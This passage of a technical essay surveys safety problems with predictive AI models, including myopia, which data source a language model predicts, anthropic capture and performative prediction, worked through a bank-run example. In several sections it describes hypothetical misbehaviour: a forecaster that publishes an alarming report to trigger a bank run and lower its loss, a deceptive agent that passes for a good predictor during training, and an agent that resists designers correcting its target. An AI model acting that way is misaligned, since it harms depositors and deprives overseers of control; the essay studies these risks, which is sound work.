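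They suggest a general rule that an agent should have no uncertainty "upstream" of its utility, though they admit they can't define the word exactly. They want to remove uncertainty about which inputs the agent receives, because this uncertainty gives the agent a reason to influence those inputs acausally. They also want to remove uncertainty about how much utility an action will bring, because they suspect it leads to power-seeking. The conditional objective does well on both counts, since the forecaster can calculate $-\mathrm{KL}(\tau(i) \,\|\, a)$ without knowing what the bank will do, whereas its log loss depends on whether the bank fails.

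The rule isn't sufficient, however. Suppose the forecaster from the previous section that wants a low log loss against the bank knows for certain that the bank is panicky. Its loss is lower if it publishes 0.95 and destroys the bank than if it publishes 0.20 and saves it. It therefore causes a bank run, even though it has no uncertainty about its inputs or its utility. The conditional forecaster avoids this because its score doesn't depend on the bank. But if $\tau$ is the judgement of a human analyst, the conditional forecaster may still be unsure what the analyst would say. Xu and Hubinger can only hope that it won't regard the analyst's judgement as something it controls.

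### The same function in another form

There is a further difficulty that Xu and Hubinger leave mostly open. A function that takes $i$ and returns a function of $a$ contains the same information as a function of the pair $(i, a)$:

$$I \to (A \to \mathbb{R}) \quad\cong\quad I \times A \to \mathbb{R}.$$

So the forecaster's conditional objective is also an ordinary objective over internal states and actions, and an objective of this kind may give an agent a reason to seek out better internal states. The type of the utility function can't be what makes the forecaster safe, because then just rewriting the function would make the forecaster unsafe.

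The difference must be in how the agent uses the numbers. Suppose we add a constant $c(i)$ to the utility of every report in state $i$. An agent that takes $i$ as given behaves as before, because the constant doesn't change which report is best. An agent that can influence its future states, and cares about them, may now prefer states with a large $c(i)$. The pair version allows comparisons between states, which a conditional agent has to ignore. In the example, the agent must not treat the higher score available on large banks as a reason to prefer questions about them.

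If a forecaster spent effort on getting easier questions, two observers could agree that it doesn't have the conditional objective. They couldn't tell from its reports on questions that somebody else chose, because both versions of the objective lead to the same reports on those questions.

### Demski's case for leaving every level open

Treating the input and the target as fixed assumes that both are correct. Abram Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* assumes instead that no loss function is perfect and no feedback is perfectly reliable. If designers respond by having the system learn its loss function, they still need a standard for that learning, which may also be wrong. Demski therefore wants a system that can learn at every level, including how to interpret the feedback it gets.

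Suppose the designers wrote a target $\tau$ that gives 0.30 for published reports and later realised that they should have accounted for depositors' reactions. A forecaster that treats $\tau$ as beyond question will go on publishing 0.30. One built as Demski wants would treat $\tau$ as evidence about what the designers wanted, and could revise it when they complained. Xu and Hubinger, who discuss this contrast themselves, agree with Demski that any level might be corrupted. Demski concludes that each level should stay open to correction, while they conclude that an agent will exploit any input it can influence and so must regard its inputs as fixed.

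Demski also wants people to be able to tell a system that a way of thinking is bad without showing that it has bad consequences, which is similar to an objective about how the predictor answers. But Demski wants this feedback to apply to the whole process. A separate overseeing level would evaluate everything below it without being evaluated itself, and the same is true of a fixed $\tau$.

A compromise might be to fix the target while the forecaster prepares each report and let the designers revise it between reports. This would give up some of what Demski wants, since the forecaster wouldn't learn for itself how to revise the target. It would also work only if the forecaster had no incentive to influence the revisions. Otherwise it could choose one report to get an easier target for the next.

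### What the predictor has to believe about itself

Whether such a predictor has a reason to influence the world therefore depends heavily on how it models itself. To have no such reason, it must treat its present question as settled, and it must not treat its present choice as deciding what it does on other occasions. Caring only about the present doesn't guarantee that it meets either condition.

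*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward now and takes 10 from it in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. But suppose the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned just as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, leaving it with $1 - 10 = -9$, whereas if it refrains, it probably gets 0. So it refrains, although it cares only about its own episode. An agent that is unsure which step it is at may also refrain. If the button instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent gives probability $q$ to being one of them, its expected reward for pressing is $1 - 10q$, which is negative once $q$ exceeds 0.1.

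The post tentatively suggests a fix, a deliberately "dumb" decision theory whose agents always think they know who they are and never make such deals with other copies. A commenter objects that being sure isn't enough, since an agent could be sure that it is in a simulation. The agent would need a fairly specific true belief about its origins, and the commenter doubts that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs that precisely.

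This behaviour can also arise without any explicit reasoning about copies. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a test in which a learner repeatedly defects or cooperates. Defecting adds ½ to its present reward, but having cooperated on the previous step adds 1. If both previous actions are equally likely, defecting earns 0 on average and cooperating earns −½, so a learner maximising only present reward should defect. Q-learning estimated the value of each action from the rewards it had received for that action. It tended to repeat its previous action, so it mostly defected after defecting, which earned −½, and cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0. In three of five runs it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time, although its settings gave no weight to future reward.

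Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always passed Krueger and colleagues' tests, but learners often failed under population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This is a toy setting, but the same selection could easily happen to forecasters. Suppose a company ran several forecasters, each with its own customers, and kept the one with the lowest average divergence. It would keep the one that always reports 0.30 for small banks, even if that forecaster had no beliefs about its customers. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that others inherit the benefits of their actions, mostly fixed the problem in the small tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

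The predictor must also not act to protect its decision function. Xu and Hubinger distinguish what an agent values from how it chooses, so an agent can value having a certain decision function but pick actions for their consequences. Such an agent might rewrite its own code, and they expect that, unless it were myopic, it would take over the world to keep the function secure. A forecaster of this kind would resist designers who wanted to correct $\tau$.

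Even if all of these conditions hold, this forecaster, like the disinterested one in the previous section, could still start a bank run without aiming to if $\tau$ gives 0.95. Having no reason to start a run doesn't give it a reason to prevent one. Krueger and colleagues draw the same distinction for people's preferences, and often think it better for a system to have no incentive to change those preferences than to have an incentive to preserve them. Preventing the run is therefore up to whoever writes the target.

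## Which source of data is the predictor predicting?

The builder of the bank forecaster could in principle write down a target report for every question, but nobody does this for a language model. Its developers train it on a large file of text, but people later give it prompts from other sources, and the file alone doesn't determine what counts as an accurate prediction for those prompts.

### The world and the camera

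In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues start from a thought experiment by Paul Christiano and co-authors. A system has learned to predict what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera shows the same thing as if the diamond were still there. A perfect predictor of the camera would give the same forecast in both cases, even if its internal model of the vault distinguished them.

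This predictor needs a model of the vault and the camera. It also needs some model of everything else, because any part of the world might affect the camera later. For example, the wall behind the camera never appears in the picture, but the picture will change if the wall collapses.

In the broad sense of "camera" that Hubinger and colleagues use, a language model's camera is the whole process that produces its training text:

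$$\text{world} \xrightarrow{\text{writing}} \text{internet} \xrightarrow{\text{collecting}} \text{raw text} \xrightarrow{\text{filtering}} \text{clean text} \xrightarrow{\text{tokenising}} \text{tokens}$$

The whole chain plays the part of the observe map in a Cartesian world model, which gives a probability for each observation in each environment state. If the predictor gives probability $P(e)$ to state $e$, it should expect the observation $o$ with probability

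$$P(o) = \sum_{e} P(e)\;\text{observe}(o \mid e).$$

The regulator's record of failed banks is a camera in this sense. Suppose every failure in the record is real, but one in ten failures is missing. If a bank's true chance of failure is 0.30, a predictor of the bank's failure should report 0.30, but a predictor of the record should report $0.30 \times 0.9 = 0.27$.

A trained predictor differs from the Cartesian model in two ways. First, the modeller supplies the observe map in the Cartesian model, whereas a trained predictor has to learn its camera from data and may learn a different one from the one its developers intended. Second, in the step that *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes, the observation can depend on the agent's latest action. A language model's pre-training text exists before the model makes any reports, so its reports can't have affected that text, though they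 may affect text collected later.

The order of the data also differs. The vault predictor predicts later pictures from earlier ones, while a language model predicts later tokens from earlier ones within a document, and the documents are in no strict date order. A document's date is therefore another hidden fact the model has to estimate.

### What a system tracks and how it answers

Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictive system by specifying which camera it tracks and how it computes its output from what it expects that camera to show. They apply this to five of the nine things they think a language model could be internally.

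They drop the other four as implausible for models with roughly human-level general abilities. A loose collection of heuristics probably couldn't predict people well, because predicting people should take some optimisation. A model of token transitions, or a simulator that picks one human at a time, would leave out the surroundings that people's writing depends on. An agent pursuing proxies such as good grammar would eventually predict worse than one that actually predicted.

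| System | Camera it tracks | How it computes its output |
|---|---|---|
| Loss minimiser | The text in the training set, given that the system is in training | Chooses the output with the lowest expected log loss |
| Long-run accuracy maximiser | The prompts it will get over a long period, with their correct continuations | Chooses a policy with the best total accuracy, even if some forecasts are poor |
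| Deceptive agent | Whatever it wants, such as the number of paperclips | Chooses the output that leads to the most of it |
| General inductor | Many possible sources of data, each with a weight | Averages the predictions for these sources by weight |
| Predictor with a fixed physical camera | One real process, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022" | Reports what that process would probably show next |

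The condition "given that the system is in training" is essential to the loss minimiser. Once the model is in use, new prompts don't belong to a training set, so the loss minimiser has to answer as if they did. The long-run maximiser's objective is similarly incomplete, since a "correct" continuation could mean the one in the training text or the one that some wider camera would show.

For the deceptive agent, "camera" refers to the subject of its environment-based objective, paperclips, rather than to a source of its data. The agent still needs a good model of the ordinary data camera, because it has to pass for a good predictor during training, but the description covers only the camera that guides its choice.

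The loss minimiser and the predictor with a fixed camera are harder to distinguish. As with the rain forecaster's two possible aims, they would produce identical reports if they tracked the same camera and couldn't affect it. So in practice they differ mainly in which camera they track.

### One data set, three continuations

Suppose developers train a predictor on notices about banks from a fixed list of websites, posted between 2015 and 2022. At least three accounts of the camera fit this data set:

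- The website camera shows what appeared on these websites until the end of 2022.
- The file camera shows whatever the developers put in the training file, including text they may add in later years.
- The open camera is whatever process best explains the data, which might be a simulated one. A general inductor tracks it by giving a weight to each candidate.

If candidate $k$ starts with weight $w_k$ and gives the data set $D$ probability $P_k(D)$, its weight after training is proportional to $w_k P_k(D)$. When every candidate gives $D$ the same probability, training doesn't change the weights. More notices from the same websites and years wouldn't change them either, as long as the candidates agreed about those too.

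Now we ask for the probability that a notice will report a failure. Suppose 30% of real notices do.

| Prompt | Website camera | File camera | General inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading of an unseen notice from June 2021 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Heading dated June 2027 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.667 |
| Heading dated June 2021, typed by a user | 0.30 | 0.30 | May predict the rest of the user's prompt |

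A page dated 2027 could appear on these websites before 2023 only if somebody made up the date, perhaps for a training exercise about a banking crisis. We suppose that the bank fails in 90% of such exercises. Developers who keep adding to their file, on the other hand, will eventually add real notices from 2027. The general inductor averages over the possibilities. If it gives weight 0.60 to the website camera, 0.39 to the file camera and 0.01 to a simulation in which the bank always fails, and all three are equally likely to produce the heading, its report is

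$$0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.39 \times 0.30 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.667.$$

Given the prompt in the bottom row, a system that predicts any stream resembling its data may treat the user's typing as the stream and continue with whatever the user would have typed next. Hubinger and colleagues think this is more likely when the prompt describes something improbable. Even a predictor with the right camera could continue the prompt this way, because the internet contains collections of prompts.

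The statement "The predictor aims to predict its data accurately" is therefore too vague to check. If the predictor reports 0.90 for June 2027, one observer will call this an accurate prediction of the websites and another a bad forecast about banks. They could resolve the disagreement by specifying the camera, including when it stops and who may change it.

Designers can also try to make the camera less ambiguous. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text in chronological order, so that the model is always being trained to predict later data, though this might train it only to predict across short gaps in time. They also suggest attaching the true date and web address to every document, so that a prompt can specify a page from 2027 using labels that were always accurate in training. Users could then put false labels on prompts without causing trouble if the model's camera covers only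 the training data, but if it covers anything that looks like that data, the false labels would be evidence that labels are unreliable.

### What language models represent about their data

Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of the time mostly wrote what somebody in the present might write under a future date, rather than predicting the future. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted an article about snow in New York in July. They drew only a weak conclusion, which seems right.

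*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's implied current year by giving it openings such as "In 1960 there" and comparing the probabilities of the next verb. The implied current year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more probable than "was" and "were". In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for an older method based on how well a model predicts text from different dates.

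van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change the year. They fine-tuned a small model on conversations that began by giving the current year, and tested it with 351 different years. When asked, it stated the year it had been given 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verbs matched only 1.7% of the time. Editing the model's weights could move either year, but no method they tried moved both reliably.

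This gives the guess about GPT-3.5 some support, because a prompt can change the date a model states while leaving its grammar in the period when its data ended. That is closer to the website camera than to a file that keeps growing. The evidence is limited, though. Counting how often years and tenses occurred together in the later pre-training data gave nearly the same implied years as the models, so the result may reflect word statistics and not a model of how anyone collected the text. The result also raises the possibility that a network has no single date when its camera stops.

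A network may also retain information about the training process. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small model on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. The questions were about real people under made-up names, so the text gave no clue to the order. A simple classifier could use the model's activations to distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the classifier hadn't seen. After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

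When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set moved to the "most recent" position. So the activations track roughly how recently the model was trained on the material, not when it was written or where it came from. Such a signal could help a loss minimiser, whose camera is the training set. But the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the signal when it predicts text. The model needed extra fine-tuning to report a name's training stage, and was then about 80% accurate.

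Models have a reason to learn about the later stages of the camera. If developers delete duplicate documents, for instance, a passage that has appeared once is less likely to appear again, and a model that has learned this can predict better. A commenter on the online version of the work by Hubinger and colleagues expects this benefit to grow as developers clean their data more thoroughly. Hubinger replied that modelling data curation can improve next-token prediction, though he thinks such self-knowledge matters less for prediction than for a model that acts directly in the world.

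### Conditioning on what the camera shows

A prompt is an observation that the predictor takes as given. Suppose the forecaster's report was sealed, and the predictor reads in the record that the bank failed. The bank must have been reassurable or doomed, so the probability that it was doomed rises from 0.20 to $0.20/0.30 \approx 0.67$. The predictor has inferred an earlier fact from a later observation. Hubinger and colleagues call this "back inference", and when a reader asked whether they expected a network to carry it out literally, the reply was that it was only a conceptual aid.

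The inference has to pass through the camera. We can ask what follows if the record says that the bank survived, but not what follows if the bank survived. Hubinger and colleagues call the kind we can ask about an observation conditional. With a record that misses one failure in ten,

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{record says survived}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.1}{0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.1} \approx 0.041.$$

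If a newspaper also reports survival, and independently misses one failure in ten, the probability drops to about 0.004. If the newspaper copies the record, the probability stays at 0.041. Adding observations helps only to the extent that they wouldn't all be wrong at the same time.

This matters because Hubinger and colleagues want to use predictors by choosing what to condition on. Their main example is research on AI alignment. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised one. The longer prompt conditions on a document that claims to solve the problem, which is very different from conditioning on a document that does solve it.

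A prompt can also change who the predicted author is. An exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by two exceptional humans in 1990, but by a computer by 2022. Similarly, asking for research better than people usually produce makes it more likely that the text came from an AI, and the predictor might then imitate an AI with bad intentions.

One possible remedy is to change the camera by removing all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict such text. Hubinger and colleagues see several difficulties with this. If any AI-written text gets past the filter, the rule "never predict AI-written text" no longer fits the data. Nobody knows how to control the way a model generalises from filtered data. And a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wanted, which the filter would let through because people wrote it.

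### Anthropic capture

A further problem for a general inductor is that its data could have come from a computer simulation, and whoever runs a simulation can decide what happens next in it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a future malign AI might try to influence the predictor's current predictions by running many simulations of it that match its real data up to some point and then diverge. They call this anthropic capture because it relies on anthropic reasoning, or working out where one is from the fact that one is making certain observations.

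Capture could happen with any prompt if the inductor gave simulations a large weight from the start. It could also happen because of the prompt. Let $\pi$ be the inductor's weight on simulated sources, $r$ the probability that a real source would produce the prompt, and $s$ the probability that a simulated one would. Then

$$P(\text{simulated} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) r}.$$

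Suppose $\pi$ is one in a million and $s = 1$, the worst case, in which the simulator has foreseen the prompt and arranged for it. The probability of a simulation is then about 0.001 if $r$ is one in a thousand, and about 0.5 if $r$ is one in a million. If the prompt describes thirty fair coins all landing heads, $r$ is about one in a billion and the probability is 0.999. The weight on simulations therefore limits how improbable a prompt can safely be.

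How serious this is depends heavily on $s$. Almost any long paragraph is extremely improbable word for word, but a simulation that copied the ordinary world would be no more likely to produce it. In that case $s = r$, and the probability stays at $\pi$. The danger comes from simulators who choose to produce the prompts we would use, and for it to arise there must be some reason for the inductor to give such simulators more than negligible weight.

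Better prompts don't offer much protection, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. A predictor with a fixed physical camera avoids the problem, even if it assigns a high probability to simulations existing, because it predicts only what certain real websites would show. But this works only if its idea of the camera is correct and rules out simulated cameras.

Hubinger and colleagues consider whether a network might never represent the possibility that its data is simulated, since representing it doesn't help in training. But a network that searched very generally for explanations of its data would include that possibility anyway. They also consider a predictor that ignores simulators on principle, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail, but such a system would probably have to be more of an agent than a predictor. They conclude that we will probably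 need tools for inspecting a network to be confident about whether it considers simulation, particularly since a network that searches this generally may be the simplest way to model a camera.

### Hudson's defence and the replies

By 2024, most of the people who wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* had moved on to other work, but one of them, Rubi Hudson, still thought the approach was promising. *The Case for Predictive Models* (Hudson, 2024) argues that an agent that chooses actions for their consequences must already be able to predict those consequences, so any such agent contains a predictor that people could extract. People could use a predictor without letting it make decisions. They would propose a plan, ask it for the likely result, and judge that result themselves.

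Hudson accepts that a predictor of camera images will predict the false image if it expects someone to hack the camera. Conditioning on hypothetical situations is meant to avoid this by restricting the predictor to cases where we are confident that the camera shows the world accurately. But a model trained on the real world may predict hypotheticals poorly. Hudson answers that this is a problem for one way of using predictors, and that other uses don't need hypotheticals. That seems correct, but a user who proposes a plan still gets a prediction of what some camera will show.

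In the comments, one critic argues that the safety proposal works only if models generalise in almost exactly the way it describes, and if users understand which condition a prompt imposes. If users just try prompts until the output looks better, the critic says, they are doing something like ordinary reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they like without knowing what produces them. The critic also objects that developers who used only careful conditioning would have to wait for larger models, which are riskier, to get the same usefulness.

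Hudson largely agrees about current models, but expects the larger ones to arrive anyway and wants to understand their problems in advance. Later experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues support the point that we don't know which condition a prompt imposes. Stating the current year is one of the simplest conditions a prompt can contain, but it usually changed the year a model stated without changing the year implied by its verbs.

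Another commenter questions whether future predictors will predict camera outputs. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, expects systems that learn from images and sound to predict a compressed internal representation, because raw sensory data contain so much unpredictable noise. The commenter suggests that such a prediction might be more like a human belief and include the fact that someone had hacked the camera. We would then need a way to translate the representation into words without giving the system a reason to mislead us.

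## What should a predictor report when the report changes the outcome?

Specifying the camera determines which data a predictor is predicting, but not what it should report when the report itself helps produce those data. This problem arises whenever the newspaper prints the bank forecaster's report.

### Solving the bank example

The chance of failure is 0.20 after a published report below 0.5 and 0.95 after a higher one. Within each range, log loss is lowest when the report matches the chance of failure, so the two candidates are 0.20 and 0.95. The table also includes 0.30, the right answer for a sealed report.

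| Published report | Chance of failure once published | Expected log loss | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.500 | yes |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.526 | no |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | yes |

A forecaster that minimises its expected log loss publishes 0.95 and helps cause the failure, because a bank that fails 95% of the time is easier to predict than one that fails 20% of the time. If an alarming report had raised the chance of failure only to 0.75, the expected loss at that fixed point would have been 0.562, and the same forecaster would have published 0.20 and calmed the depositors. The forecaster chooses the more predictable result, regardless of which is better for depositors.

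A predictor of the sealed world publishes 0.30. This overstates the bank's risk by ten percentage points, but the bank is safer than if the predictor had published nothing.

A third kind of forecaster only tries to report the probability it believes, without trying to improve its score. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein (2023), in a post on the Alignment Forum, point out that such a forecaster has no preference between fixed points. Both 0.20 and 0.95 would be truthful, so something other than truthfulness has to decide between them. They think training may well produce this kind of forecaster, because it is simpler than a loss minimiser. Both must estimate the probabilities, but a loss minimiser must also work out which report would score best, and this doesn't improve its score on training data that the reports can't affect. This is a reasonable argument about what training favours, but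 it doesn't explain how the forecaster would choose between fixed points.

The sociologist Robert Merton told a parable, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Self-fulfilling prophecy*, about a bank ruined by a rumour that it was insolvent. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit. Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that some economists doubted that a correct public prediction of social events was possible, until Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in 1954 that one can exist. Their proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which requires the chance of the outcome to change continuously with the report.

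If the probability of the outcome doesn't vary continuously with the report, there may be no correct report. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose published probability of failure is 0.5 or more. Rescued banks fail with probability 0.05, and other banks fail with probability 0.80. Every report is then wrong, since reports of 0.5 or more lower the probability to 0.05 and reports below 0.5 leave it at 0.80.

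### Performative prediction and retraining

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative when it changes what it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give several examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. A lender that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A hospital that predicts a patient's death may withdraw life-saving treatment. A performative prediction can also make itself false. For example, a hospital that predicts a patient will have to come back may arrange extra care that prevents the return.

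The standard formalism uses a distribution map $\mathcal{D}$, which gives the distribution of data $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, Q)$ is the expected loss of model $\theta$ on data from distribution $Q$, then *Dissecting Performative Prediction* defines two targets:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta,\, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})\big), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta,\, \mathcal{D}(\theta)\big).$$

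A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data it causes, holding those data fixed. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when we also count its effect on the data. If a forecaster gives every bank the same report $p$, the map sets the failure rate at 0.20 when $p$ is below 0.5 and 0.95 otherwise. The reports 0.20 and 0.95 are both stable, but only 0.95 is optimal.

The survey says the optimal point is typically more desirable because it has the lowest loss. That makes sense when the loss measures what we care about, but in the bank example it means preferring the collapse. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stability as a standard for predictors. With a strictly proper score, a stable report is always a fixed point, and stability doesn't reward a predictor for choosing one fixed point over another.

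Developers can reach a stable point by retraining. Suppose they publish a report of 0.30 on many similar banks, observe that 20% fail, and retrain the forecaster on the results. It now reports 0.20, and further retraining changes nothing. Had they started with 0.60, 95% of the banks would have failed, and the forecaster would have settled at 0.95. The forecaster ends up accurate in both cases, and no step compares the two stable points. In the example with the regulator, retraining never settles, and the report alternates between 0.80 and 0.05.

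Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank example has a smoother reaction. If the newspaper reports a probability $p$ of a bank run, the actual probability is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9),$$

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining from anywhere below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and from anywhere above it to 0.9. A small difference in the first forecast can therefore decide whether the bank survives.

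A predictor's forecasts can also drift without anyone publishing them. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes people who secretly watch an algorithm's share price predictions. They buy when it predicts a rise, pushing the price up, but do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of a rise are therefore rarely wrong, while its predictions of a fall often are, so it gradually stops predicting falls. One remedy is to tell the algorithm what people did, so that it can learn the real cause of the rise. The post also argues that pre-training on existing text gives a language model no incentive to manipulate the answer.

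Performative effects also make a predictor's record harder to interpret. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that developers train on a sample and then use on a whole population, when either may react to its predictions. In the worst case, people's reactions make the predictions come true in the sample but fail in the population. Suppose developers try out the bank forecaster in one town, starting from 0.60, and it settles at 0.95 with an excellent record. If they then use it for banks whose depositors don't read its reports, 30% will fail, and the expected loss will be 2.11, compared with 0.611 for an honest report. The paper proves bounds on this kind of error and illustrates them with German labour-market records, for predictions used to decide which job seekers receive training. The bounds become weaker as more people receive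 training because of the predictions.

### Scoring rules for a forecaster with influence

Log loss rewards honesty when the true probability is fixed. If the true probability is a smooth function $f(p)$ of the report, the derivative of the expected loss is

$$L'(p) = \frac{p - f(p)}{p(1-p)} + f'(p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At a fixed point the first term is zero, but the second is not, unless the report has no effect at that point or $p$ is exactly one half. So a forecaster at a fixed point can usually lower its loss by moving away from it. This doesn't show up in the invented bank example, because the bank's chance of failure is constant on either side of 0.5. With Oesterheld and colleagues' function, the best report under log loss is about 0.97, which makes the chance of a run about 0.94. The forecaster exaggerates because doing so makes a run slightly more certain.

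Other scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction has a single fixed point but the forecaster does better by reporting something else. If the reaction is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point (leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1). The researchers simulated 948 random reactions with five possible outcomes. Under the quadratic score, another common strictly proper rule, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

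With only two outcomes, designers who know a limit on how sharply the chance of failure responds to the report can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close to the truth as they like. But the stakes under such a rule vary enormously, so an error near one probability might cost a human expert millions of dollars while the same error near another might cost only a few cents. The rule also favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so the forecaster still has a preference about what happens to the bank. With three or more outcomes, for example if the bank could also be taken over, no proper scoring rule achieves the same accuracy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model that includes audits.

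Another approach, which Boeken and colleagues consider, is to ask for a forecast conditional on whatever carries the report's influence. For the bank, this is whether depositors read a reassuring or an alarming article. The forecaster would say "0.20 if they read a reassuring article and 0.95 if they read an alarming one", and there is only one correct answer of this form. They prove that if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition blocks every route from the report to the outcome.

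Even when a correct answer exists, the forecaster may have no reason to give it. Suppose an editor reads the two conditional forecasts and prints the article with the lower predicted chance of failure. If the forecaster is honest, the editor prints the reassuring article, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.500. If the forecaster falsely claims that the reassuring article leads to failure with probability 0.99, the editor prints the alarming one, and the expected loss is 0.199. Nobody tests the false claim about the reassuring article, because that article is never printed. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally have this weakness.

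One of their solutions is to subtract the part of the loss due to the outcome's unpredictability, leaving only the divergence between the report and the true probability. Published reports of 0.20 and 0.95 then both score zero, and a report of 0.30 scores 0.026. A forecaster that minimises this score behaves like the truthful reporter and no longer gains from the collapse. But the scorer has to estimate the true probability, which requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions. That may be feasible for small loans but is hardly feasible for a single large bank.

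*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition instead. Two predictors answer the same conditional questions, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. If both forecast honestly, each scores zero whether the editor prints the alarming article or the reassuring one, so neither gains by steering the editor towards the easier case. The paper proves that only zero-sum competition has this property. In a toy environment, models trained this way didn't learn to influence outcomes even when the setting rewarded it. The method requires a decision-maker who acts on conditional forecasts, and the newspaper's readers have no such person between them and the report.

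### Removing the path from the report to the score

We can also draw the problem as a causal diagram. The report affects the depositors, the depositors affect the bank, and the loss depends on both the report and the bank:

$$\text{report} \to \text{depositors} \to \text{bank} \to \text{loss}, \qquad \text{report} \to \text{loss}.$$

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if it would benefit from influencing that thing separately from all the other effects of its decision. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea by asking whether such a separate choice would matter to the agent. It would matter to the forecaster, because if it could choose the depositors' reaction independently of its report, it would choose a panic and then report 0.95.

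*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) removes such incentives by counting only the effects of a decision that travel along approved paths. For the bank, we would approve the direct path from report to loss and block the one through the depositors. The forecaster then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(p,\, Y_{\bar a})\big],$$

where $Y_{\bar a}$ is what the bank would have done if the forecaster had taken some fixed baseline action $\bar a$. The report $p$ no longer affects the outcome that determines the score.

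The designer has to choose the baseline, and the baseline determines the answer. The forecaster reports 0.30 if the baseline is a sealed report, 0.20 if it is a published reassuring report, and 0.95 if it is a published alarming one. The method also needs an accurate causal model to calculate what would have happened under the baseline. It removes the forecaster's reason to exploit the report's effect on the bank, but not the effect itself. The report can still affect the bank when the newspaper appears, so failure is not environment-determined in the sense used for Cartesian frames.

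### Consequence-blindness

These methods aim to make a predictor consequence-blind, which is Hudson and Treutlein's term for a predictor that ignores the consequences of its report when choosing what to report. Hudson and Treutlein don't want the predictor to choose good consequences instead, because it would then need good values, and the reason for building a predictor was to avoid that requirement.

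Several other properties sound similar but allow more.

| The forecaster | What it ignores | Could it publish 0.95 to get a better score? |
|---|---|---|
| is myopic | effects on its other forecasts | Yes, because the lower loss is on the present forecast |
| follows causal decision theory | what its choice implies about copies of itself and similar predictors | Yes, because the report causes the bank run |
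| predicts the sealed world | nothing, necessarily | Not on this forecast, but perhaps on later ones |
| is consequence-blind | all effects of its report | No |

Asking a forecaster to predict a sealed, counterfactual world determines what the forecast is about, but not why the forecaster gives it. Hudson and Treutlein compare this to asking someone whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the question is about fiction, but may still choose an answer to impress their friends. Similarly, a forecaster that wants easier questions next month might distort its report about the sealed world, because real people will read it. A myopic forecaster wouldn't do this, so predicting the sealed world and being myopic protect against different things.

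Consequence-blindness includes myopia and goes further than causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its action causes. Hudson and Treutlein describe a consequence-blind predictor as following a "lonely" causal decision theory, in which it also ignores its influence on other agents. A prediction can affect the world only through someone who learns of it, so the predictor has no influence left to consider.

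Even so, consequence-blindness doesn't tell us which number the forecaster will publish. It still has to assume something about what the depositors will read. Hudson and Treutlein suggest replacing the predictor's report, in its own model of the world, with the output of a simpler predictor or with a probability distribution over possible reports. If the simpler predictor always says 0.30, the depositors stay calm and the forecaster reports 0.20. If the distribution is split evenly between reports above and below 0.5, the forecaster reports

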